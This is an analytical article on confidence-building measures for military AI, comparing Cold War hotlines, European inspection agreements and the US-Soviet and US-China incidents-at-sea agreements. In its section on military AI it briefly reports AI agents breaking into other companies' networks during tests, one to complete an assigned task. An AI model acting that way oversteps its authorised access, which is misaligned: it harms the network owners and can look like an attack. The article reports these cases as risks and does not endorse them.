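# Confidence-building measures for military AI: lessons from cyber, space and incidents-at-sea agreements

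## What are confidence-building measures, and which dangers of military AI could they reduce?

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to make their military activity more predictable to one another and so lower the risk of a war none of them wants. Most are voluntary and not legally binding. A government may announce a large exercise weeks ahead, keep a direct line open to a rival government, or tell its captains how to behave near foreign warships. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War, and diplomats later extended it to outer space and cyberspace. Whether it can also work for military AI became a practical question in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

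The United Nations describes confidence-building measures as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats this as the standard definition. The definition is broad, and borderline cases need some care.

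### Arms control, law and norms

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the think tank CNAS, define arms control as agreement to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons or features of weapons. A treaty that caps the number of missiles changes what each side could do in a war, whereas a promise to announce missile launches leaves both arsenals as they were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) makes the same distinction, crediting confidence-building measures with reducing risk through openness and cooperation, and arms control with doing so through agreed limits. By that standard, the new US-China channel is not arms control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that it would neither slow either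 country's AI work nor shift the balance between them, and that it has no means of enforcement or verification.

Confidence-building measures vary in how firmly they bind states. In the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the Helsinki agreement between 35 European and North American states, governments wrote that giving notice of manoeuvres "rests upon a voluntary basis". The US-Soviet hotline, by contrast, was set up by a signed agreement that entered into force. States can also come to expect each other to keep voluntary commitments. According to Puscas, states have reacted sternly when others abruptly stopped reporting after decades of doing so, although no treaty required them to continue.

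Some governments distrust confidence-building measures for this reason. In UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, several states have insisted that such measures must not replace a binding treaty, and Pakistan has argued that they make sense only alongside binding rules. The United Kingdom has answered that a treaty could not reduce the risks alone and would need confidence-building measures to work in practice.

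Horowitz and Scharre count efforts to spread norms, or shared expectations about proper conduct, among the broadest confidence-building measures. One such effort is the US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles, under which systems should be reliable and governable. A narrower and more useful definition requires an act that the other side can notice, such as sending a message, answering a call or keeping a distance.

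### Four working types

The UN's repository sorts confidence-building measures into five categories, and Puscas uses three. Four categories are enough to compare measures for AI with those for the sea, space and cyberspace.

*Exchange of information* covers forces, budgets, doctrine and policy. In 1981, the UN set up a standard report that governments can use to tell one another what they spend on their militaries.

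*Notification and communication* measures concern particular events. For example, a state that plans to launch a spacecraft tells others beforehand so that nobody mistakes the rocket for a missile. This category also includes the hotlines and points of contact that carry such messages.

*Rules of behaviour* set out how forces should act when they meet. The best-known example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships.

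*Observation or constraint* goes furthest. For example, states let foreign officers watch an exercise, or agree not to hold very large exercises without long notice. Constraint overlaps with arms control and is the type that states adopt least often in large multilateral forums. Puscas found that most examples come from bilateral or regional agreements.

### From the hotline to Stockholm

Fear of surprise attack led to the first proposals. The Soviet Union suggested safeguards in 1954, and a conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 but recessed without conclusive results. Progress was faster after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That December the United States proposed, among other measures, a direct link between capitals, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963).

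The hotline was a teleprinter link whose cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each government agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The Americans wanted to keep the link for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but saw no need to list every possible use in advance. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation".

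The Helsinki conference brought the term "confidence-building measures" into diplomacy twelve years later. The CSCE states promised at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and the host decided how many could come and what they could do. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers.

The same states went much further in Stockholm in 1986. The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (U.S. Department of State, 1986) lengthened the notice to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Above 17,000 troops, the host had to invite observers from every participating state. States had to announce exercises with more than 75,000 troops two years ahead. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and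 the other had no right to refuse. According to Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, the state had to answer within 24 hours and admit inspectors within 36, and they could inspect for up to 48 hours.

Twenty-three years passed between the teleprinter hotline of 1963 and the agreement on inspections in 1986. Richter's explanation is that stronger measures became possible once the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to relax its relations with the West. The State Department's account likewise dates the breakthrough to the late summer of 1986, when Moscow showed that it would accept inspection on its own soil. The hotline doesn't fit this pattern well, since it directly followed the Cuban missile crisis, the worst crisis of the Cold War. Measures that are easy to set up and reveal little seem to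 depend more on a recent scare than on good relations.

### What counts as military AI

AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces use for recruitment and managing spare parts as well as for fighting. Rivals have little reason to worry about the administrative uses, but four other uses could plausibly start or widen a conflict.

The most visible are uncrewed systems, which are vehicles and aircraft with nobody aboard, and autonomous systems, whose software selects actions without a human approving each one. A drone steered by a pilot on the ground is uncrewed but not autonomous. Drones had been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz by the time of the CNAS paper.

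Decision-support software sorts intelligence, forecasts an opponent's moves or recommends targets, but leaves the decision to people. It has no physical form for a rival to see, so it is easy to overlook.

Cyber agents are AI programs that find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Those tests were civilian, but if a military agent unexpectedly broke into a foreign ministry's network, the intrusion would look exactly like an attack.

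The last use is early warning and nuclear command, where errors have the longest history and the worst consequences. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an American missile launch that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) connects that episode to the 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

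### Three routes to a conflict nobody chose

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because an act was accidental, unauthorised or misread. AI can contribute to it in three ways, and different measures apply to each.

The plainest danger is malfunction. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) gives examples such as a navigation fault that sends a drone off course, an image classifier that mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles, and an air-defence system that fires at something harmless. Learning systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those of their training, a problem engineers call brittleness. Crises are rare and provide little training data, so the systems are least reliable when failure matters most. Hostile tampering can produce the same visible failures, but Puscas's *AI and International Security* treats it as a separate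 class of risk. The harm depends on where and when a failure happens. A supply error inside one army concerns nobody else, whereas a drone that drifts across a tense border may draw fire. If the drone's owner notices the fault, a prompt message to the other side could help.

On the second route, the machine acts as programmed but does something its commander would have forbidden. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human officer can balance these two aims. In 2021 they thought that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance at all, but current language models can interpret it. An AI system can still pursue its goal by means that nobody wanted. In the tests that Biddle describes, OpenAI's software broke into another firm's servers to complete a task that engineers had given it.

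Loss of contact makes this worse, since one reason for giving a vehicle autonomy is to let it carry on when the radio link fails, and a vehicle without a link cannot receive a recall order. Human forces have had the same problem. Soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans after diplomats had signed the treaty that ended the War of 1812, because the news travelled slowly. A message sent after such an act is a poor remedy. Rules that both sides agree on beforehand, and that programmers can build into the vehicles, look more promising.

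The third route is a rival's uncertainty about intent. If an autonomous boat fires on a patrol vessel, the government that owns the vessel must decide whether the other side's leaders meant the shot as a signal or it was an accident. The same doubt arises when a human gunner fires, but software may also fire without anyone intending it. A government that did intend the shot could blame the software, and its rival knows this, so an explanation over a hotline helps only as far as the rival is willing to believe it.

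A military can also be misled by its own use of AI. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders planned to intercept the ship. The report was false, and an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it, Biddle writes. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

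*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) repeats the claim that the episode "almost started a war", but that is the judgement of one of CNN's sources, and nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to a boarding. The near-interception alone is enough to show the mechanism. People were in charge throughout, and Keating takes the case as a warning against relying on human oversight alone. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have exposed the mistake sooner, but it would also have revealed what Washington suspected.

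Speed makes these dangers worse. Two automated systems can react to each other, as trading algorithms have done in financial markets, before an officer on either side understands the first event. This can happen even without combat as a whole outrunning human control, a scenario that Chinese writers have called a battlefield "singularity" and American writers "hyperwar". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes the danger to this mixture of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is more cautious. It considers proxy wars in which a local force's autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and rates this pathway only "somewhat likely" to raise the probability of great-power war, partly because Cold War rivals managed to de-escalate under high pressure and partly because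 AI may also help crisis managers.

To use a hotline, officials have to draft a message, translate it and find someone with authority to answer. That may be quick enough to prevent a second exchange of fire, but it is unlikely to prevent the first. Notices and rules avoid this delay because states settle them before the encounter.

### What they cannot do, and how to tell whether they work

Confidence-building measures do not repair faulty software, and they will not stop a government that wants to escalate. Such a government can break a rule, ignore a call, or send a false notice as cover. Puscas lists deception, selective compliance, and policy shifts after a change in domestic politics as common problems, and adds that the measures do not address the root causes of a conflict.

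Confidence-building measures may limit the damage even when they fail to prevent fighting. India and China had several agreements covering their disputed border when their troops clashed there in 2020. Both sides generally refrained from using firearms, as they had promised in 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the number of deaths down.

It is better to ask four separate questions about any measure than to judge it simply a success or failure. Did states adopt it, did they use it, did they obey it when relations were bad, and did fewer or milder incidents follow? The answers can differ widely, as the Helsinki rules of 1975 show. Thirty-five states adopted the rules and used them. Between 1975 and 1986, by Richter's count for the OSCE, governments gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres, and foreign observers attended 47. The count leaves out manoeuvres that governments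 should have announced but did not, so it cannot give a rate of compliance. But when relations were strained after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, states applied the rules in what Richter calls a "limited and selective manner".

The Helsinki figures contain no evidence on the last question, which will usually be the hardest to answer. Incidents may become rarer because a rule works, or simply because ships stay in port.

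## How do incidents-at-sea agreements work, and have they reduced incidents?

An incidents-at-sea agreement sets rules for how rival warships and aircraft behave when they meet in or over international waters, and gives the two sides a private procedure for complaints. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first one in May 1972. The United States and China later adopted many of the same provisions in several texts, with worse results. Comparing the two records helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the rivals' existing wish to avoid incidents.

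### The behaviour that led to the talks

Early in the Cold War, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along and sometimes across the Soviet border to photograph bases and record radar signals, and Soviet forces attacked some of them. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one estimate that more than 200 American airmen died. During the 1960s, the encounters shifted to the sea because the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet and sent it to watch the American one.

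American and Soviet crews flew low over each other's ships, aimed weapons at them, shone searchlights into their bridges and deliberately bumped them, which was known as "shouldering". Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes two of the worst cases. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to the aircraft carrier USS Essex several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard the plane. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flights from another carrier.

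The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

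Redden and Saunders think that Moscow changed its mind probably mostly because it feared escalation, though they admit that the evidence does not allow a precise weighting. An air incident usually involved a few planes controlled by officers on the ground, but a collision at sea could draw in other ships nearby, and in 1970 the Soviet navy had held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders doubted that some of their young captains had the maturity or skill to operate so close to American ships. By then, Soviet intelligence ships were also working off both American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ones were near Soviet waters, so both navies stood to gain if the harassment stopped.

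### The duties in the text

The agreement obliges captains to follow the international regulations for preventing collisions, the "rules of the road", which governments were still negotiating in early 1972. It adds duties for situations those regulations do not fully cover. Ships operating near each other must stay well clear. They must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations, and formations must not manoeuvre in recognised shipping lanes. A ship may follow and observe a foreign warship, but it must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*).

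Neither side may simulate attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges. Pilots must take particular care around ships that are launching or recovering aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Governments should generally give three to five days' warning of any action that could endanger shipping or flights, such as a missile test, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

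The two navies also needed a way to communicate without a common language, so in 1974 they adopted a table of signals that crews can send by flag, lamp or radio. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) reproduces examples from a US Navy instruction, in which "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises and "ZL3" means that it has received a signal but not understood it. A captain who sees another ship's missile launcher turn can therefore learn that the ship is preparing for an exercise, if the other captain sends the signal and tells the truth.

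During the negotiations, the Soviet delegation asked for a fixed minimum distance between the two sides, and the Americans refused. Pedrozo thinks they were right because he fears a fixed distance would be used to push surveillance away. "Well clear" therefore remains a judgement of seamanship. A captain can make that judgement by eye, but an uncrewed vessel would need it in some other form. The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

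In May 1973 the two sides added a protocol that protects merchant and fishing ships from simulated attacks but places no duties on those ships. This suited Moscow, which had a large commercial fleet and a navy that could not protect all of it.

### How a complaint travels

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, shows how the procedure works. A captain who thinks a Russian crew has broken the rules reports it at once by message. Navy headquarters can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché in Washington soon afterwards. Under the instruction, these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", and a government that wants to protest formally has to use the diplomatic channel.

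Within 15 working days the unit must also submit a detailed file containing a chronology, the ships' positions, courses and speeds, the signals each side sent and acknowledged, and a reconstruction of the encounter on a chart. Video is the most convincing evidence, preferably with part of the reporting ship in the foreground to give perspective. Close-up intelligence pictures have limited value because they show equipment rather than the whole encounter. Commanders must prepare the same kind of file when the Russians accuse an American crew.

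Delegations from the two navies discuss the year's files at an annual review, which the countries take turns hosting. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right, as Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. That review produced the protocol on merchant ships.

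David Winkler, a naval historian who has written the fullest account of the agreement, stresses the privacy of these meetings. The US Navy had a stamp for documents that only the two sides were to read. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023, he quotes Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s. Schoette heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had violated the agreement and say that the pilot would be punished. An admiral could admit this because it would not appear in the next day's newspapers.

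The complaints also changed what crews did. In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans raised a recurring form of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He also said that the US Navy changed its procedures after the Soviets objected to the way American fighters closed in on their bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising his own service's agreement, but a purely self-serving account would probably have left out concessions by both sides.

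### Afghanistan, a shot-down airliner and the Black Sea

The agreement's first serious test came in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. The two navies had no serious incident, which Pedrozo partly credits to the agreement.

Relations were much worse by the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States sent a landing ship, the USS Harlan County, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and complained of six Soviet violations in eight days and two more later that month. The Pentagon considered postponing the annual review, which was due in Moscow in May. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) reports that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against this because Moscow might accuse the Americans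 of breaching the agreement and insist on renegotiating it, and because the review was the proper place to seek redress for the violations. The American delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Harassment returned in September 1983, when Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage of KAL 007, a Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down near Sakhalin Island. The US Navy protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped, according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. The Soviet delegation was conciliatory at the 1984 review. Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought that Soviet admirals valued the agreement partly because it set their service apart from the rest of the Soviet military,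 which had no such relationship with an American counterpart.

The reviews continued through most crises in US-Soviet relations. Washington postponed the 1985 meeting for six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but the navies still met that year. According to Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the agreement provided the only direct contact between the two militaries for part of the 1980s, and officers also used it to discuss other concerns.

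The US-Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement did not prevent two Soviet frigates from deliberately bumping two American warships, the USS Caron and the USS Yorktown, off Crimea on 12 February 1988. The American ships were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They were asserting the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross a state's coastal waters if they do no harm there. Moscow held that warships needed permission.

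The two navies had written the 1972 agreement for encounters on and over the high seas, not for a state's coastal waters, and the two governments were in any case arguing about the law, not seamanship. In June 1989 they signed a second agreement, which extended the method to dangerous military activities on land and in territorial waters, such as the hazardous use of lasers and interference with command networks. That September they settled the legal dispute with a joint statement that warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission.

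Close passes have continued since the Cold War. In April 2016, Russian attack planes flew within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. The U.S. and Russian navies met in Naples that June and reaffirmed the agreement (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*, 2016). They met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The agreement was still in force at the end of 2023, but it is unclear whether the annual meetings have continued.

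### How many incidents?

Writers usually quote a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo gives this figure, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, but no underlying dataset. Lehman also said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he didn't give a number.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with the figure of 100 incidents a year. According to Bogart's review, Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters between American and Soviet or Soviet-aligned forces from 1945 to 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies together. At 100 a year, three years would produce more incidents than Winkler lists for 1945 to 1972. The counts must use different definitions. Any list would include a bomber crashing beside a carrier,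 but some might leave out a searchlight shone at a ship's bridge.

Reporting habits also distort the figures. Before 1972 crews had no agreed list of violations to report against, so some of the earlier harassment probably went unrecorded. The later figures are also too low, at least for recent years. In the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), headquarters told the fleet that it was underreporting incidents with Russian forces and that this weakened the American position at the annual consultations. Crews had been judging whether an encounter was "safe and professional" rather than whether it broke the agreement, so they might never report a simulated attack from beyond visual range, for example.

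No source gives the number of times the two navies met, which would matter most for interpreting the incident counts. Forty incidents would be one in every 10 encounters if the navies met 400 times, but one in every 100 if they met 4,000 times.

### Would incidents have fallen anyway?

Incidents at sea had already dropped once without an agreement. Redden and Saunders describe a marked fall from late 1968 through 1969, after the United States had complained but before the Soviet Union had agreed to talk. The numbers rose again in 1970 with the large Soviet exercise. Governments tend to negotiate when a problem is at its worst, so some of the improvement after 1972 may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period. Détente may also have contributed, because a Soviet leadership that wanted arms control and a summit with Nixon had reason to restrain its captains with or without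 an agreement.

The 1980s offer better evidence that the agreement worked than the fall in the 1970s does. Détente had ended, and changes in American strategy were bringing the two fleets into contact more often, so under either rival explanation the old behaviour should have returned. Winkler's dissertation finds that, with small exceptions, crews remained correct and professional. In some cases one side dropped a particular practice after the other complained, which is also hard to explain by the political climate, since it was worsening. These accounts come mostly from American participants recalling their own work, and Soviet files might be less flattering. Still, it seems likely that the agreement reduced harassment on the high seas, though nobody can say by how much.

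### The American agreements with China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations, but they copied the practice of regular, confidential consultations with alternating hosts. The text had neither the signals nor the detailed rules of the 1972 agreement. At the meetings, American officers wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft should avoid each other, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military issues.

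On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. Officers did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until a special meeting in Guam in September. Wider military contacts between the two countries stopped for more than a year.

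In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable of the Impeccable's underwater listening equipment and then stopped in its path. The Pentagon called the manoeuvres dangerous. Beijing rejected the complaint as contrary to the facts.

More detailed rules came in 2014. That April, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao, China, endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures that grew out of the US-Soviet signalling system. In November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters. Its annex on ships included the old ban on simulated attacks with guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes. An annex on encounters between aircraft followed in 2015. On paper, the two countries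 now had nearly everything that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1972.

China took fewer risks at sea for a while. Townshend and Medcalf, in *Shifting waters*, noted that Beijing had begun to embrace confidence-building measures and had toned down its aggressive conduct, but they linked this to a shift in strategy towards quieter forms of intimidation. If they are right, the agreements were as much a result of the calmer period as a cause of it.

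It did not last, and by 2022 American officials were accusing China of growing provocation, according to Strating (2023) in *Assessing Military and Non-Military Incidents at Sea in the Asia-Pacific*. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count by its own criteria, and it does not show how many intercepts were safe. The United States had also increased its military activity in the region since 2018, according to Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) in *Crisis Avoidance*. More patrols create more opportunities for risky intercepts, but extra flights alone probably do not explain so steep a rise.

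### Why similar rules worked differently

American and Chinese officials disagree about whether the patrols should take place at all. Most happen within 200 nautical miles of the Chinese coast, in China's exclusive economic zone, where China has special rights over fish, oil and other resources. The United States, like most countries, treats these waters as open to foreign militaries. China regards surveillance there as hostile and illegal, and wants it to stop.

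Rules for safe encounters can't settle that argument, and they may work against China's aim. Redden and Saunders interpret the harassment as a deliberate attempt to make the patrols riskier so that Washington will fly fewer of them. They describe it in the strategist Thomas Schelling's words, as a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threat works only if an accident is possible, so a promise to keep every encounter safe would remove it. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people, but "we care about national security more". Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews were following orders to be more aggressive.

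The Soviet Union, by contrast, had a global navy and wanted access to distant waters as much as the United States did. The two usually took the same side in negotiations on the law of the sea. Their worst clash of the 1980s happened in the Black Sea, one of the few places where they disagreed about navigation rights. Redden and Saunders found that the Chinese navy behaved cooperatively and professionally towards the Americans in the Gulf of Aden, where both were protecting shipping from pirates, in the same years that Chinese vessels were harassing American ships near China. Since the navies and the collision rules were the same in both places, disputed waters explain the harassment better than national character or poor training.

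Professional navies still help, because an agreement binds only those who have signed it. Pedrozo attributes most of the interference with American ships between 2005 and 2009 to Chinese fisheries and oceanographic agencies, with civilian trawlers and cargo ships joining in later. A navy-to-navy agreement would have covered none of them. The Chinese navy's own conduct improved over the same period, so a count of encounters between warships would have shown progress while other crews took over the harassment. The experts whom Kulkarni and colleagues consulted wanted to extend the 2014 code to coast guards and private vessels and make it legally binding, but they ranked this only tenth among their proposals and put mandatory incident reporting to regional centres first.

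Publicity has made frank reviews harder, because a navy whose pilot has been publicly accused has little to gain from admitting fault in a closed meeting. The Pentagon released images and video with its 2023 figures, and publicised a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American B-52 bomber. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would now admit to bad flying, as the Soviet admiral once did. The United States still has a reasonable case for publishing, since private complaints had not stopped the intercepts and allied governments needed to know about them.

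Winkler also blames the level at which the agreements were signed. Warner and Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their governments, whereas the American agreements with China are between defence ministries. Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan, and the hotlines between the two countries have a poor record of use. He therefore recommends a new agreement signed by the two presidents. Pedrozo opposes one, arguing that China would use the negotiations to seek limits on surveillance and that the existing collision rules are sufficient. A presidential signature might well keep the annual meetings going through a crisis, but it would not change China's view of the patrols. The meetings with Moscow worked largely because both delegations wanted to keep watching each other safely.

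That condition could still develop. In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought that China might become more accommodating over the following 10 to 15 years, as its navy grew and its economic interests spread. Its navy has grown faster than any other, yet intercepts surged about a decade into that period. So far, a larger fleet has not been enough to give China the interest in restraint that the Soviet Union had.

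President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen military channels with the United States, and talks under the 1998 agreement resumed in Hawaii in April 2024. In the most serious known near miss since then, American commanders planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because of a false AI-generated report. Rules on distance and signals would not have addressed this danger, because every vessel involved could have followed them until the order came to stop the ship.

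## Do rivals answer their hotlines in a crisis?

Asking Beijing about the Chinese ship would have required American commanders willing to call and a Chinese official with the authority to reply. Neither condition is easy to meet. Rival governments have set up many direct lines since 1963. Some have carried urgent messages during a war, and others have gone unanswered.

### What a working link needs

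The Moscow-Washington line has the most thorough routine for staffing and testing. Operators and translators staff the American terminal in the Pentagon day and night. For decades the Americans sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets every odd hour, usually a clearly non-political passage from literature or a reference book. The tests let operators find faults early. The original cable had several, including one caused by a Finnish farmer who cut it with a plough. In 1978 the two governments moved the traffic to satellites.

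Agreed formats save time and prevent misunderstanding. On the leaders' line, the receiving side translates each message. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988 to exchange arms control messages, use standard forms. A duty officer fills in the fields, and the other side already knows what each one means.

It is harder to ensure that the person who answers has enough authority. A duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived, but cannot say whether a missile launch was an accident. Either the line must reach a leader quickly, or the officer who answers must have standing permission to deal with a narrow subject, such as keeping aircraft apart.

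### Moscow and Washington in 1967 and 1973

Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first crisis message over the hotline on 5 June 1967, the day Israel attacked Egypt. Over the next six days he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages. The line had been tested for four years, but problems remained. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled discovering that it ended in the Pentagon and having to get it extended to the White House. The American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin. Johnson's first reply opened with their answer, "Comrade Kosygin", and some Soviet officials wondered whether he was making fun of them.

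On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, killing 34 of its crew. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American carrier aircraft were heading for the ship and why, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet officers would have had no explanation from Washington for American warplanes flying towards a war that Moscow's allies were losing.

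Two days later Kosygin threatened action, "including military", unless Israel halted its advance in Syria. Johnson replied mildly that he was pressing Israel to stop, while ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The ceasefire took hold that day. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights and achieved its aims, which may have mattered more than the messages.

The line played a smaller part in the next Arab-Israeli war. On 23 October 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to protest that Israel was advancing in breach of a ceasefire, and President Nixon replied over the line. A day later Brezhnev sent a much more dangerous letter, saying that the Soviet Union might act alone in Egypt. This time he went through his ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, who read the letter to Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. The Americans put their forces on worldwide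 alert that night and left Moscow to detect it, because they wanted the Soviet leadership to worry and a reassuring message would have made that less likely.

Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to Freeman and McFarland (2026), two American specialists on China. Their *Seatbelts for Speeders* also quotes Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, who in 1983 called the hotline "invaluable in major crises".

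### A line between air operations centres

When Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, a Russian general gave the Americans about an hour's notice by visiting their embassy in Baghdad. American aircraft were already flying over Syria to attack the Islamic State group. Three weeks later the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. It set rules for pilots and opened a telephone line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and Russian officers at their base in western Syria. The officers did not need to agree about the war, and the Pentagon insisted that they would not share intelligence or targets.

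Washington used the line to warn Russian officers before it fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017. Moscow announced that it was suspending the memorandum, and did so again in June after an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet, but the calls continued or soon resumed. *Reducing Military Risk in Europe* (Anthony 2019) cites a Pentagon statement that both sides were still using their channels in April 2018, during another confrontation over chemical weapons and days before American, British and French missiles hit Syria. Russia had good reason to keep answering, because its own pilots were at risk.

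The line had a more troubling test in February 2018, when several hundred fighters attacked a base near Deir ez-Zor that held American troops. American officers called the Russians, who replied that none of their people were involved. The Americans then bombed the attackers, who included Russian mercenaries, and killed many of them. The Russian officers may have lied or may not have known, but either way their answer was false. Even so, the call probably made it easier for both governments to avoid treating the battle as a clash between their armies.

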